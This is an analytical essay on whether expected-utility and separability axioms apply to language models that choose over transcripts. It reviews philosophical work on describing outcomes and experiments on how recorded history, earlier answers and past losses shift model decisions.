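Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in a debate about whether advanced AI will pursue goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes the view Shah was attacking, which is that advanced AI will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. That view draws on "coherence arguments", which include money pumps. Roughly, the reasoning is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility gives something up for nothing, so a highly capable agent will maximise it and will therefore pursue goals.

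Shah replied that the last step doesn't follow, because every policy maximises some utility over histories. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises the utility function that gives it a point for each twitch. Nobody would say the robot is trying to achieve anything, and no trader can leave it worse off by its own standards. So we can't infer whether a system has goals just from the fact that we can describe it as maximising expected utility.

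This seems right, but Shah's argument leaves room for other reasons to expect goals, such as training. If developers reward a model for the money it holds at the end of a session, every circular trade lowers its reward, and training will tend to remove such trades. A utility function can assign high value to three pointless payments, but this training would work against a model that acted on it. Grace disputes Shah's conclusion and argues that the coherence arguments do create a force towards goal-directed behaviour. The two positions are less opposed than they look if this force acts on agents that already care about outcomes to some extent, since Shah's twitching robot doesn't care about any.

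The professor's case needs the same extra premise. Calling it a mistake to pay $60 for nothing assumes that the professor cares about money and contracts and not about having a record of payments. For a language model, that assumption can't come from the axioms, but it might come from the model's instructions or training.

### What if the model samples its answers?

The proof assumed that the model always takes the same action at the same transcript. Suppose instead that it answers A 88% of the time and B the rest. The expected utility of a random choice lies between the expected utilities of the options, so randomising can be best only if A and B are equally good. Always answering A or always answering B would then be just as good. The reward in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* likewise makes a policy uniquely optimal only if the policy is deterministic.

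This limit makes the construction nearly trivial for a language model. At any temperature above zero, the formula for token probabilities gives every token some chance. If we penalise only the tokens that a model would never produce, we penalise none, so every transcript scores zero and every model is optimal.

The state could also include the random number that the software draws when it picks a token. The transcript and that number together determine the choice, so the proof works again, but the transcript is then only part of the state.

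Rafailov and colleagues get a unique optimum differently, by changing what the agent maximises. They use a standard objective that adds a bonus for randomness to the expected reward. The bonus is a constant times the entropy of the choice, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. Suppose the constant is 1, the reward for A is 2 and the reward for B is 0. Always answering A then scores 2. An even split scores 1 plus a bonus of 0.69, or 1.69. Answering A 88% of the time scores 1.76 plus a bonus of 0.37, or 2.13, which is the maximum. A model with a logit gap of 2 between A and B produces this same 88% split at temperature 1.

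Over a longer text, a logit plays the role of the total future reward from choosing that token, including the bonuses still to come. If we leave out the extra term that Rafailov and colleagues include for staying close to a reference model, the reward for adding token i to transcript x is

r(x, i) = u_i(x) − τ log Σ_j exp(u_j(xi)/τ)

The second term is the value of the longer transcript xi, and it is absent for the token that ends the text. Any set of logits gives such a reward, so Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always optimal for some reward function, though the function may not be smooth or well behaved. We also can't recover the function from behaviour alone, because adding the same number to every logit at one transcript changes the rewards but not the probabilities. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) extends the result from single tokens to blocks of tokens,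 so it also covers whole answers.

But an agent with this objective doesn't maximise expected utility. If A and B bring the same reward, it prefers tossing a coin to taking either, because only the toss earns a bonus. Machina's mother had the same preference about the treat, and it violated independence. So a language model that samples is optimal for some objective over transcripts, but any objective that makes its random choice the only optimal one must violate independence, the axiom that treating the whole transcript as the state was meant to preserve.

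### How far may reward depend on the past?

An agent could care about more than its final payoff without valuing transcripts in a completely arbitrary way. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, has axioms for such preferences. They came from work on the reward hypothesis, the claim that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of an agent's rewards.

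Bowling and colleagues show that this claim is trivial if the reward may depend on the whole history. Suppose the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility over histories, with a utility function u. Let the reward for a step t after history h be the amount by which that step changes the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. If a session is worth 0 at the start, 5 after one step and 3 after two, the rewards are the changes in value, 5 and −2, which add up to 3. The intermediate values cancel, so any utility over transcripts, including one that gives points for matching a policy, can be written as a sum of rewards. But in general an agent would need a complete memory of its history to compute those rewards.

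To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, we have to restrict the preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, do this with an axiom that they call memorylessness. Let τ be any path that ends in state s, and let L and M be lotteries over what happens from s onwards. The axiom says:

τ·L ≿ τ·M exactly when L ≿ M

In other words, putting the same past in front of two futures must not change which of them the agent prefers. This is separability for agents that care about what happens along the way. Together with the four axioms of expected utility, it implies that the utility of a path has the form

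u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

where τ is now the path that follows step t, and m(t) is a positive number. A step can add something to the total and can raise or lower the stakes of everything that follows, but it can't reverse the agent's ranking of what follows. To get a plain sum of rewards, in which m(t) is always 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom called additivity.

Bowling and colleagues reach nearly the same formula with their own axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Under this axiom, putting step t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. They prove that if this factor may also be larger than 1, their axiom and memorylessness allow the same preferences. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity assumption and get a formula of the same shape in which each reward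 is a list of numbers. The agent compares the first entries and looks at later ones only to break ties.

These axioms rule out some ordinary goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review results showing that a reward that depends only on the most recent state can't express every division of policies into good and bad. For example, suppose the goal is to make two different picks, so AB and BA are good while AA and BB are bad. If the reward for each pick ignores the other pick, the rewards for AB and BA have the same total as those for AA and BB, because each pair of sequences includes A and B once each as the first pick and once each as the second. So the two good sequences can't both score higher than the two bad ones. A reward that takes account of the first pick can express this goal.

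Bowling and colleagues give another example, in which an agent dislikes variation in its total reward. It first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent values a plan at its average total minus three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, and the plan is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, and the plan is worth 1. The better plan therefore requires it to choose 0 after receiving 1. If it considers only future reward at that point, it will choose 1 and break its plan. It can keep the plan only if its choice depends on the first reward, and Bowling and colleagues say that adding to the state solves the problem.

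Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also suggest including more of the past in the state when preferences violate memorylessness. But if the state is the whole transcript, only one path leads to each state, so the axiom has no two pasts to compare. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (2021)* similarly raises the question of whether a reward based on history requires changing the state space too. So memorylessness restricts a language model only if we first choose a smaller state, such as the contract the professor holds and the money left. The professor's second visit to contract A then differs from the first only by the missing $60.

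### When the model edits its transcript

The argument so far assumes that the transcript only grows. But the models that Liu and colleagues train delete parts of their transcripts, and other systems they describe replace a long history with a summary. The state is then only the text that remains, so two different pasts can lead to the same state, and the model has to treat them alike. Suppose a model plans to gamble 65% of the time in the two-stage game but then removes every trace of the first stage. Its arrival transcript becomes the control transcript, so it gambles only 22% of the time and cannot keep to its plan. To behave like Machina's agent, it would have to keep a note of the plan or of the risk it has already faced. In Liu and colleagues' system, a deleted message leaves a stub, so the model may still be able to tell that something is missing. The points construction still works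 after deletion only if someone else keeps the full log. The remaining text may not show what the model did earlier or what it was reading at the time, so the model would be maximising a score that it could no longer calculate.

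## Which differences between transcripts may a consistent agent respond to?

If any difference between two transcripts can justify a different choice, then no choice is inconsistent. Philosophers have argued for decades about a very similar problem, how finely to describe the outcomes of a decision, and most of what they found also applies to transcripts.

### How finely to describe an outcome

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells the best-known example, which comes from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, yet they make sense. The usual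 repair is to split staying at home into two outcomes, one with cowardice and one without. Maurice's ranking is then no longer circular, with home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and home with cowardice.

Unfortunately, the same repair can make anybody's preferences consistent. Filipović's other character, Herb, buys shares and wants only a good return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat whenever Volkswagen is the alternative. If "Fiat when I could have had Renault" and "Fiat when I could have had Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without some constraint on how outcomes are described, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin, 2021, *Can Redescriptions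 of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

Under Broome's constraint, we should treat two outcomes as different exactly when the difference would justify preferring one to the other. Another version allows outcomes to be described in any detail, but requires the agent to be indifferent between them when their differences justify no preference. Cowardice plausibly makes an outcome worse, so Maurice may count staying at home as two different outcomes. Herb may not do the same with Fiat, since the name of the rejected company does not affect his return. In the two-stage game, "3,000 after a danger that is over" differs from plain "3,000" only if the danger gives the agent some reason to prefer one to the other.

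Other philosophers let the agent determine which differences count. James Dreier distinguishes outcomes wherever the agent actually has a preference between them, and tests for this with an imagined choice. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative was Rome", because once mountaineering is on offer the alternative isn't Rome, but he can imagine that choice. If he would prefer staying home when it isn't cowardly, then cowardice is what moves him. If he had just never noticed that his preferences form a circle, they are irrational after all. Lara Buchak draws another rule from Pettit's *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991). It distinguishes outcomes by the properties the agent wants or wants to avoid, such as being cowardly. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is really a separate rule, since those properties are just the agent's reasons for the preferences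 Dreier asks about.

Dreier objects to Broome that an outsider can often think of a good reason that the agent doesn't have. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may be polite, but politeness doesn't justify the choice if the person had some other reason for it. Dreier's own test has the opposite weakness. Herb passes it because he would sincerely rather have Fiat-next-to-Renault than Volkswagen. Filipović thinks that any standard set by the agent will be too permissive in this way, because the agent uses the same interests both to decide which outcomes to distinguish and to rank them. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, adds that an agent would have to work through every imaginary comparison of this sort to be sure of passing. If the outcomes are whole transcripts, there are too many comparisons to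 work through in practice.

A standard from outside the agent can rule Herb out only if it relies on a view about what is worth caring about. In Filipović's variation, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. To decide whether this feeling justifies splitting the outcome, Broome has to decide whether it makes staying at home worse, and the axioms of decision theory don't settle that. This is awkward because part of the axioms' appeal was that they require only that preferences fit together, not that they be sensible. Mamou and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would both add something from outside the axioms. Mamou would keep the axioms neutral and leave the question to a separate theory of which descriptions are legitimate. Schwarz would keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function.

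Baccelli and Mongin set a stricter test, which is whether a redescription still works when applied consistently. People often explain the Allais preferences by regret. In Raiffa's urn, if the prize for an orange ball is $1 million, someone who gambles and gets nothing has given up a certain million and regrets it. If the prize for an orange ball is nothing, they would probably have ended up with nothing anyway, so the regret is weaker. If we treat getting nothing with strong regret and getting nothing with weak regret as different outcomes, independence no longer applies. But someone who plays safe should also feel regret when the gamble would have paid $5 million, and once we include that, whether the redescription works depends on how the regrets balance. Baccelli and Mongin find that fully developed theories of regret and disappointment either preserve independence or produce Allais's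 pattern, but never both. And as Thoma points out in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, an agent could care only about money and still have the Allais preferences, which leaves no regret to include in the description.

### When a past chance still matters

Fairness is a better reason to let the past affect a choice. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a chance of getting a good can be valuable in itself, and that a 50% chance may be worth more than half as much as the good. In one of their cases, a decision maker can give a good to R, or toss a coin to decide between B and G, which slightly reduces the winner's benefit. Suppose a 50% chance is worth 60% of the good and the reduction is 5%. The toss is then worth 2 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 1.14, against 1 for giving the good to R. If the decision maker tosses the coin and B wins, giving B the good now produces a benefit of 0.95, while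 giving it to R would produce 1. The question is why the decision maker should not then give it to R.

Bradley and Stefánsson answer that changing it would destroy the benefit that B and G got from the toss. This seems right, because a toss gives nobody a chance if the decision maker was always going to ignore the result. Whether B and G ever had a fair chance depends partly on what happens after the toss, so a decision maker who considers the toss is still considering something the present choice can affect.

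Bradley and Stefánsson reach a different verdict on the Allais preferences, and their reasoning also applies to the two-stage game. The agent has already run the 75% risk whichever option it takes now, and taking the sure 3,000 doesn't spoil anything the first stage achieved. If the agent wants to avoid risk or regret, the sure sum does that as well after the first stage as it would in a fresh offer. They would therefore have such an agent plan from the start to take the sure 3,000, even if it would choose the 20% chance of 4,000 in a single-stage choice. This gives up reduction and keeps separability, the reverse of Machina's solution. One could still include the past risk in the description of the outcome, but they think this violates the spirit of separability even if it satisfies the letter.

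### Sorting the contents of a transcript

Part of a transcript can justify answering differently in the arrival and control versions of the game if it gives the agent information about what lies ahead or changes what the payoffs are worth. A consistent agent should ignore any part that does neither.

| What the transcript contains | Example from the two-stage game | Responding to it is |
|---|---|---|
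| Evidence about payoffs | "The last player chose B, won, and never got the money." | Learning |
| Changes in wealth or obligations | "You owe a friend 3,000, due tonight." | A legitimate difference in value |
| Risks already borne | "The game had a 75% chance of ending at stage one." | Neither, unless the risk was part of treating someone fairly |
| The agent's own earlier words | "Before stage one, you said you would take B." | Neither, unless they record evidence or a promise |
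| Irrelevant details | "Stage one ran on a Tuesday." | Neither |

An agent that learns from a loss can look like one that is upset by it. Suppose an agent values money at its face amount. It is 95% sure that the gamble is honest, with an 80% chance of paying 4,000, and puts the other 5% on the gamble being rigged so that it never pays. It values the gamble at 0.95 × 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,040, so it turns down the sure 3,000. Then its transcript records that another player gambled and lost. An honest gamble loses 20% of the time and a rigged one always does, so the agent's confidence that the gamble is honest falls to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.05), or about 79%. The gamble is now worth about 2,533, and the agent takes the sure 3,000. One loss has reversed its choice, but the agent is still consistent, because as far as it can tell the continuation problem has changed. If it had been certain of the 80% from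 the start, the loss would not have changed its beliefs, and learning could not justify the switch.

Debts and promises can justify a different choice without any such inference. The sure 3,000 is worth more to an agent who must pay a friend tonight, and an agent who has promised its user not to gamble has a reason to take it, which a fresh agent does not have. Filipović generally wants to describe outcomes coarsely, but he accepts some history of this kind in the descriptions. He borrows an example from Dreier, in which $100 that was stolen differs from $100 received as a gift, whatever else is on offer. By contrast, "Fiat when I could have had Volkswagen" differs from "Fiat when I could have had Renault" only in what the agent turned down.

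The agent's own earlier words are harder to classify. Broome (2001) argues in *Are intentions reasons?* that forming an intention doesn't create a reason to act on it. If it did, an agent could turn a bad choice into a good one just by deciding on it. Consistency does require an agent not to take A while still intending to take B, but this doesn't make B the better option. So having said "I'll take B" is not, by itself, a reason to take B. A resolute agent needs a further argument, such as McClennen's that its earlier and later selves both gain from keeping to plans.

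A sentence like this in a language model's transcript could sum up a calculation from figures that are no longer in the transcript, in which case the model can learn from it. If the user has relied on the sentence, it may amount to a promise. An experimenter may also have inserted it, in which case the model never said it. The words can be identical in all three cases, so the right classification depends on where they came from and what people did with them.

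Even details that look irrelevant can carry information. If a shop lists the option it recommends first, for example, the order of its menu is a clue. The style of a question may also be a clue, and a model that learns to use it well can become exploitable as a result.

### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this for a model that predicts its training text perfectly. Suppose two authors, Ann and Bob, wrote equal shares of that text. Ann always asserts a certain claim and Bob always denies it. Ann writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and casually otherwise, and Bob does the reverse, where ρ measures how strongly style correlates with author. If ρ is 0.2, Ann writes formally 60% of the time and Bob 40% of the time.

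1. The model meets the claim in a formal prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ann is writing is (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the model gives the claim a probability of 60%.
2. In a casual prompt, the same calculation gives 40%.
3. A trader treats these probabilities as prices for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. The trader sells the model a ticket for 0.60 in the formal conversation and buys one from it for 0.40 in the casual conversation.
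4. If the claim is true, the trader collects 1 on one ticket and pays out 1 on the other. If it is false, neither ticket pays. The trader keeps 0.20 in both cases.

The sure profit is always ρ. Each conversation is consistent on its own, since 60% for the claim and 40% for its denial add up to 100%. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because standard training rewards these two answers and never compares them. Dragonevskiy concludes that only a training objective that compares answers across prompts can close the gap. Dragonevskiy also finds such gaps when small open models answer the same question in two formats.

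One objection is that the model is not being irrational. It conditions on evidence, and style in the training text is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that style stops being evidence once the model is in use. The person asking can choose formal or casual wording at will, and that choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The model correctly predicts what Ann or Bob would write next, but this does not tell the person asking whether the claim is true.

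The reply works for Ann and Bob, but it needs care in practice because wording sometimes carries information. Someone who asks in Russian whether 17-year-olds may drive probably has a different country in mind from someone who asks in English, so the two answers should perhaps differ. Dragonevskiy handles such cases by requiring equal prices only for wordings that the deployer (whoever puts the model into service) has declared to have the same meaning. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the proof of the model's incoherence depend on the deployer's declaration as well as on mathematics. The declaration plays the same role as Broome's requirement of indifference.

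### Who decides that two transcripts are the same?

A difference isn't necessarily irrelevant just because a trader can make money from an agent that responds to it. Suppose Maurice is about to go mountaineering. He pays a little to go to Rome instead, and then a little more to stay at home. The trader now offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up where he started. He has lost money even though his preferences over the finely described outcomes are not circular.

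Broome objects that this is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, because the trader's last offer took away the evening at home without cowardice that Maurice had just bought. Filipović replies that the trader cheated nobody and knew nothing that Maurice didn't. Their underlying disagreement is about what Maurice owned before the last offer. If it was just an evening at home, he has been foolish, but if it was an evening at home without cowardice, he has lost something and paid to limit the damage. The trader's profit is the same either way, so we can't use it to decide which description is right.

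Somebody therefore has to supply the standard, and the verdict depends on who does. A model might play the two-stage game for a user, gambling on arrival but taking the sure sum in the control. If the standard is the model's own preferences, a concern for past risks would excuse the difference, but so would almost any other concern we could attribute to the model. A user who wants the money and doesn't care how the game reached its second stage would treat the two transcripts as the same state and the difference as a mistake. But the deployer may have told the model to stick to any plan it announces to a customer. If the model announced that it would gamble, then it should gamble on arrival, and a model that took the sure 3,000 in both transcripts would be at fault.

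## What have experiments found when only the recorded past is changed?

Years before anyone ran a similar experiment on language models, economists compared how people played the arrival and control versions of the two-stage game. Their experiment is a good guide to what a fair test needs.

### The test in people

Cubitt and colleagues recruited volunteers at the University of Nottingham to choose between £8 and a chance of £14. A control group faced no risk before choosing, while two other groups first had to survive a game with eight squares. One group picked a single square, knowing that six of the eight would end the game with nothing. The other picked six squares, one after another, knowing that only one of the eight was a losing square. The chance of getting through was 25% in both games, since 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 equals 2/8. The survivors therefore differed in whether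 they had come through one risk or six, but not in how likely they had been to survive.

Rival theories made opposite predictions about how surviving a risk affects later gambling. Machina's agent still counts the 75% risk after surviving it, so it should gamble more often, regardless of the number of steps. People who don't like to push their luck should gamble less often after surviving one risk, and least often after surviving six.

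| Recorded past | People who reached the choice | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 56% |
| One risk survived | 50 | 48% |
| Six risks survived | 46 | 52% |

Neither prediction came true, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With only 144 choices, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The pooled results for all survivors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 23 percentage points in gambling to a rise of about 11.

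Even a rise of 11 points would be much less than Machina's theory suggests for these participants. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 54% of them preferred a 75% chance of £30 to £18 for sure, but 88% preferred a 15% chance of £30 to a 20% chance of £18. If the survivors had judged their choice as part of the whole game, their choices should have shifted by roughly 34 points. Only 4 of the 144 mentioned the past when explaining what they chose.

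This design isolates the effect of history. The experimenters stated every probability, so surviving the squares gave people no new information about the gamble. The squares cost nothing and paid nothing, so survivors were no richer or poorer than the control group. Each person made only one paid choice, so nobody could treat it as part of a longer series of bets. Survival was random, so the survivors weren't an unusually bold group.

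Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* seem to take different risks after good luck than after bad luck. But luck also changes which prizes are left and what the banker offers, so, as Cubitt and colleagues point out, it's unclear from the show whether the history or the new situation is responsible.

Model studies should meet the same standard. A new conversation for each run prevents carry-over between runs. It is harder to write two transcripts that describe different pasts but the same odds, the same money in hand and the same reasons to want money.

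### Sunk costs

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a business exercise that psychologists have long used to study sunk costs. The model plays a finance executive who invests $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, it sees how the divisions have done and splits another $20 million between them. In another version, a predecessor made the first investment. In the original experiment, people gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

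The model did the reverse. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment, averaged over 500 runs per case.

| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The large difference between the columns comes from learning. A division's results over five years are evidence about what it will earn next, so a good investor would use them. Separability depends on whether it also matters who made the first investment. After bad results, this made a difference of $0.53 million, less than 3% of the budget but too consistent across runs to be chance. After good results, there was no clear difference.

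Even the $0.53 million may not be due to the recorded past alone. In the version where the model made the first investment, the prompt also included a warning that senior management was watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgment, which changes the stakes of the second decision. The model also picked the first division in that version, whereas a random draw picked it in the other, so the two rows may contain different mixes of divisions, with different financial records.

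The comparison tests the effect of responsibility rather than of sunk costs, because $10 million had already been invested in every case and only the person responsible varied. Testing whether the lost money itself mattered would require a version in which nobody had invested anything, or in which the earlier sum was $1 million or $50 million, with the same results and prospects for both divisions.

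Barkett and colleagues also made the model an adviser to a vice president who wanted to put more money into a failing division. The model supported this plan in none of 500 runs. But it supported reinvestment in only 5.6% of runs when the division had recovered, so something in the proposal other than sunk costs may explain the lack of support.

The result was much more dramatic in their fourth study, where the model gave a declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget while the other division was gaining. The prompt told the model that it was a vice president of finance who had championed the declining division for over twenty years. The vice president's stock options depended on that division, and the prompt added a loss of reputation, a possible dismissal, a divorce and a child's college fees.

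This doesn't isolate sunk costs, because stock options and jobs involve future gains and losses. Suppose giving the declining division another $10 million would add $100,000 to the value of the options, but would help the company less than giving the money to the other division. A vice president who joined last week with the same options would have the same selfish reason to favour the declining division, so the choice needn't have anything to do with the twenty years, though it may be bad for shareholders.

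Barkett and colleagues compared the 68.95% only with an even split. A better comparison would be a vice president with the same options, job worries and family expenses but no history with the division. Any difference between the two would come from that history. The prompt also described the character as a leader confronting sunk costs, which is close to an instruction to show the effect.

### A model's own earlier answers

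The best evidence that a model's past can change its choice comes from a geography quiz. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then repeated the question in a second prompt that either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and asked for a final answer.

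The second prompt also included advice attributed to another language model, along with a stated accuracy for that model, from 50% to 100%. The experimenters had invented the model, so they could make its advice agree with the first answer, disagree with it or be blank. They tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. These averages include the effect of the advice. The comparison with blank advice best isolates the effect of showing the first answer, because the transcripts differ in nothing else. With blank advice, Gemma never changed an answer that was shown, and the published averages imply that it changed about 12% of those that were hidden.

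Some of that 12% is sampling noise, since Kumaran and colleagues ran the model at temperature 1. But noise doesn't explain why the changes stopped when the answer was visible. Showing the model its first answer also changed the probabilities it sampled from. Its confidence in that answer, measured from its logits, rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The model's first answer shouldn't count as new evidence about the city, because it came from the same weights reading the same question. Suppose the model gives 16.8 degrees a 70% chance of being right, then samples 16.8 as its answer. Seeing that answer later should leave the probability at 70%. An answer produced by long reasoning could count as evidence, since it might record work that the model would otherwise have to repeat, but here Gemma answered directly.

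Kumaran and colleagues repeated the test after telling the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model changed 31.3% of answers when it couldn't see them and 33.2% when it could. This is a good reply to the argument that the model's first answer is a kind of second opinion because its probabilities vary a little with the wording of a prompt. If the answer were useful for that reason, it should be at least as useful when it came from another model.

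They also checked two more mundane explanations. One was that the model had copied its earlier answer without looking at the question again. To test this, they asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, averaged over all kinds of advice, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it usually did look at the question again.

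The other possibility was that text in the prompt outweighs what a model remembers from training. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so the model no longer had to rely on memory. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2% of cases) than when it could not (33.2%).

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all, so the researchers couldn't analyse it in the same way.

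This looks like a real violation of separability, since the question and the two options are the same and the prompt allowed the model to change its answer. One could defend the model's choices as consistent by supposing that it values agreeing with itself, but the task is to give the correct latitude, and a user who wants that doesn't benefit from such a preference.

The advice in the quiz, by contrast, is meant to influence the model's answer. Suppose the model is 90% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to (0.9 × 0.4)/(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86%, so it should keep its answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, it changed its answer after such advice more than half the time unless its confidence was above 92%.

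Learning from the advice can't justify this much change, and it can't justify any when the adviser is right only 50% of the time on a question with two options. Gemma was told in the prompt that such an adviser is no better than a coin flip, but it still switched to the adviser's answer more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 77%.

### Feeding back a whole decision

In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) tested models newer than Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, alongside older ones, in February and March 2026. They gave the models Korean-language dilemmas from student life that had no correct answer. They prompted each model to sort the situation into facts, guesses and emotions before choosing an action. In one condition, they then gave the model its whole output and asked again.

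They counted how often the action changed between the first and second decision. For the 12 newer models in their main analysis, the rate was 38.5% without the earlier output and 6.9% with it. All 12 changed their action less often when given the earlier output, and half of them never reversed a decision they were shown.

The drop is less impressive than it looks, because the elaborate format seems to have caused much of the instability that the record then removed. Lee and Park report a reversal rate of only 8.0% for a plain prompt without the sorting exercise. They also left GPT-4.1 mini, whose rate rose from 23.1% to 28.1% when it was shown its earlier output, out of the main analysis. OpenAI had announced the model's retirement just before the tests, but the odd result was also one of the reasons for leaving it out.

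With the earlier output visible, older models' reversal rates ranged from 1% to 85%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed 82% of its decisions. When Lee and Park held one earlier output fixed and asked repeatedly, models chose the same action almost every time, so the reversals weren't mainly random variation. The record itself influenced the choice, and in some models it made a reversal more likely.

This is harder to interpret than the quiz because the text fed back included the model's reading of the facts, its guesses about what they left open and its reasons for the action. In an ambiguous dilemma, a guess about what a friend meant can legitimately settle what to do. A model that starts from this guess when deciding again therefore has a slightly different problem from one that starts with only the story.

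A fairer test of separability would keep the facts and guesses and change only the recorded action. If the model then followed whichever action was recorded, that would show that the past choice itself affects its decisions. The study shows that earlier output can make a model much steadier or much less steady, but it doesn't separate the effect of the choice from that of the analysis that came with it.

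### Wins and losses at a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a slot machine with a starting balance of $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the models lost ten cents per dollar bet on average, and a player who wanted to make money should have stopped at once. Before every bet, the prompt listed the earlier bets and their results.

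The six models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. In some games they could only bet $10 or stop, and in others they could choose their stake. All six went bankrupt more often when they could choose. Depending on the model, the bankruptcy rate was 0% to 3.1% with the fixed bet and 5% to 72% when the model chose its stake.

Lee and colleagues measured the model's reaction to a loss by the change in the share of its balance that it staked. When the model could choose its stake, this share rose by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. The 58% rise may not be loss-chasing, because a loss also leaves the model with less money and so changes the decision problem it faces over the remaining bets.

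Arithmetic alone can produce such a pattern, even if the player ignores past results. Suppose a player always bets $20 and starts with $100. A loss leaves $80, so the share of the balance being bet rises from 20% to 25%, a relative increase of a quarter. After a win, the balance is $140 and the share falls. With the fixed $10 bet, the share rose by about 10% after a loss for this reason.

The measure also counts every fall in the share staked as zero. Suppose a player ignores wins and losses and tosses a coin before each round to decide whether to stake 10% or 20% of the balance. The share doubles a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same or falls, so the average "rise" is 25%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the share can rise simply because the balance shrinks, and they fairly describe their measure as one of risk exposure.

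The models may also have been learning the chance of winning from their results, because half of the prompts didn't state it. But losses should lower a player's estimate of that chance. A player who starts out considering every win rate equally likely would estimate it at 2/7, or about 29%, after one win and four losses. A machine that pays three times the stake is worth playing only if the win rate is above 33%, so this player should stop. Learning may explain why a model starts to play, but it doesn't explain why a model would raise its stake after a run of losses.

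Ignorance of the odds doesn't explain the bankruptcies either. When the prompt stated both the win rate and the payout, Llama 3.1 8B still went bankrupt in 79% of games with freely chosen stakes. Continuing to play is a mistake for anyone who wants money, but it violates separability only if the model would have played differently with the same balance and a different past.

The researchers traced most of Llama's bankruptcies to one feature of the rules.

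| Who set the stake | Average rounds played | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 every round | 1.0 | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 1.9 | 5% |
| The model, again every round, up to $70 | 15.9 | 85% |

The model rarely went broke unless it could change its stake after a loss. This is useful to know for anyone who gives a model a budget, but the experiment varies the options the model has next. After losing $70 under the first rule, the model must risk its last $30 or stop. Under the last rule, it can bet $5. The experiment therefore shows that this model is more likely to go broke when it can change its stake, but not how a recorded loss affects its choices when everything else is equal.

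In a side experiment, Lee and colleagues changed only the text. They gave the model a prompt containing a sample game, in which a player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes, and then had it play the usual game. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could choose its bet size, it went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the example with rising stakes. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini showed no clear difference, and neither did Gemini with fixed bets. Both examples contained an arithmetic mistake that overstated the balance after a win. The mistake was larger in the example with rising stakes, which made that strategy look more profitable, so Gemini may partly have learned from false evidence.

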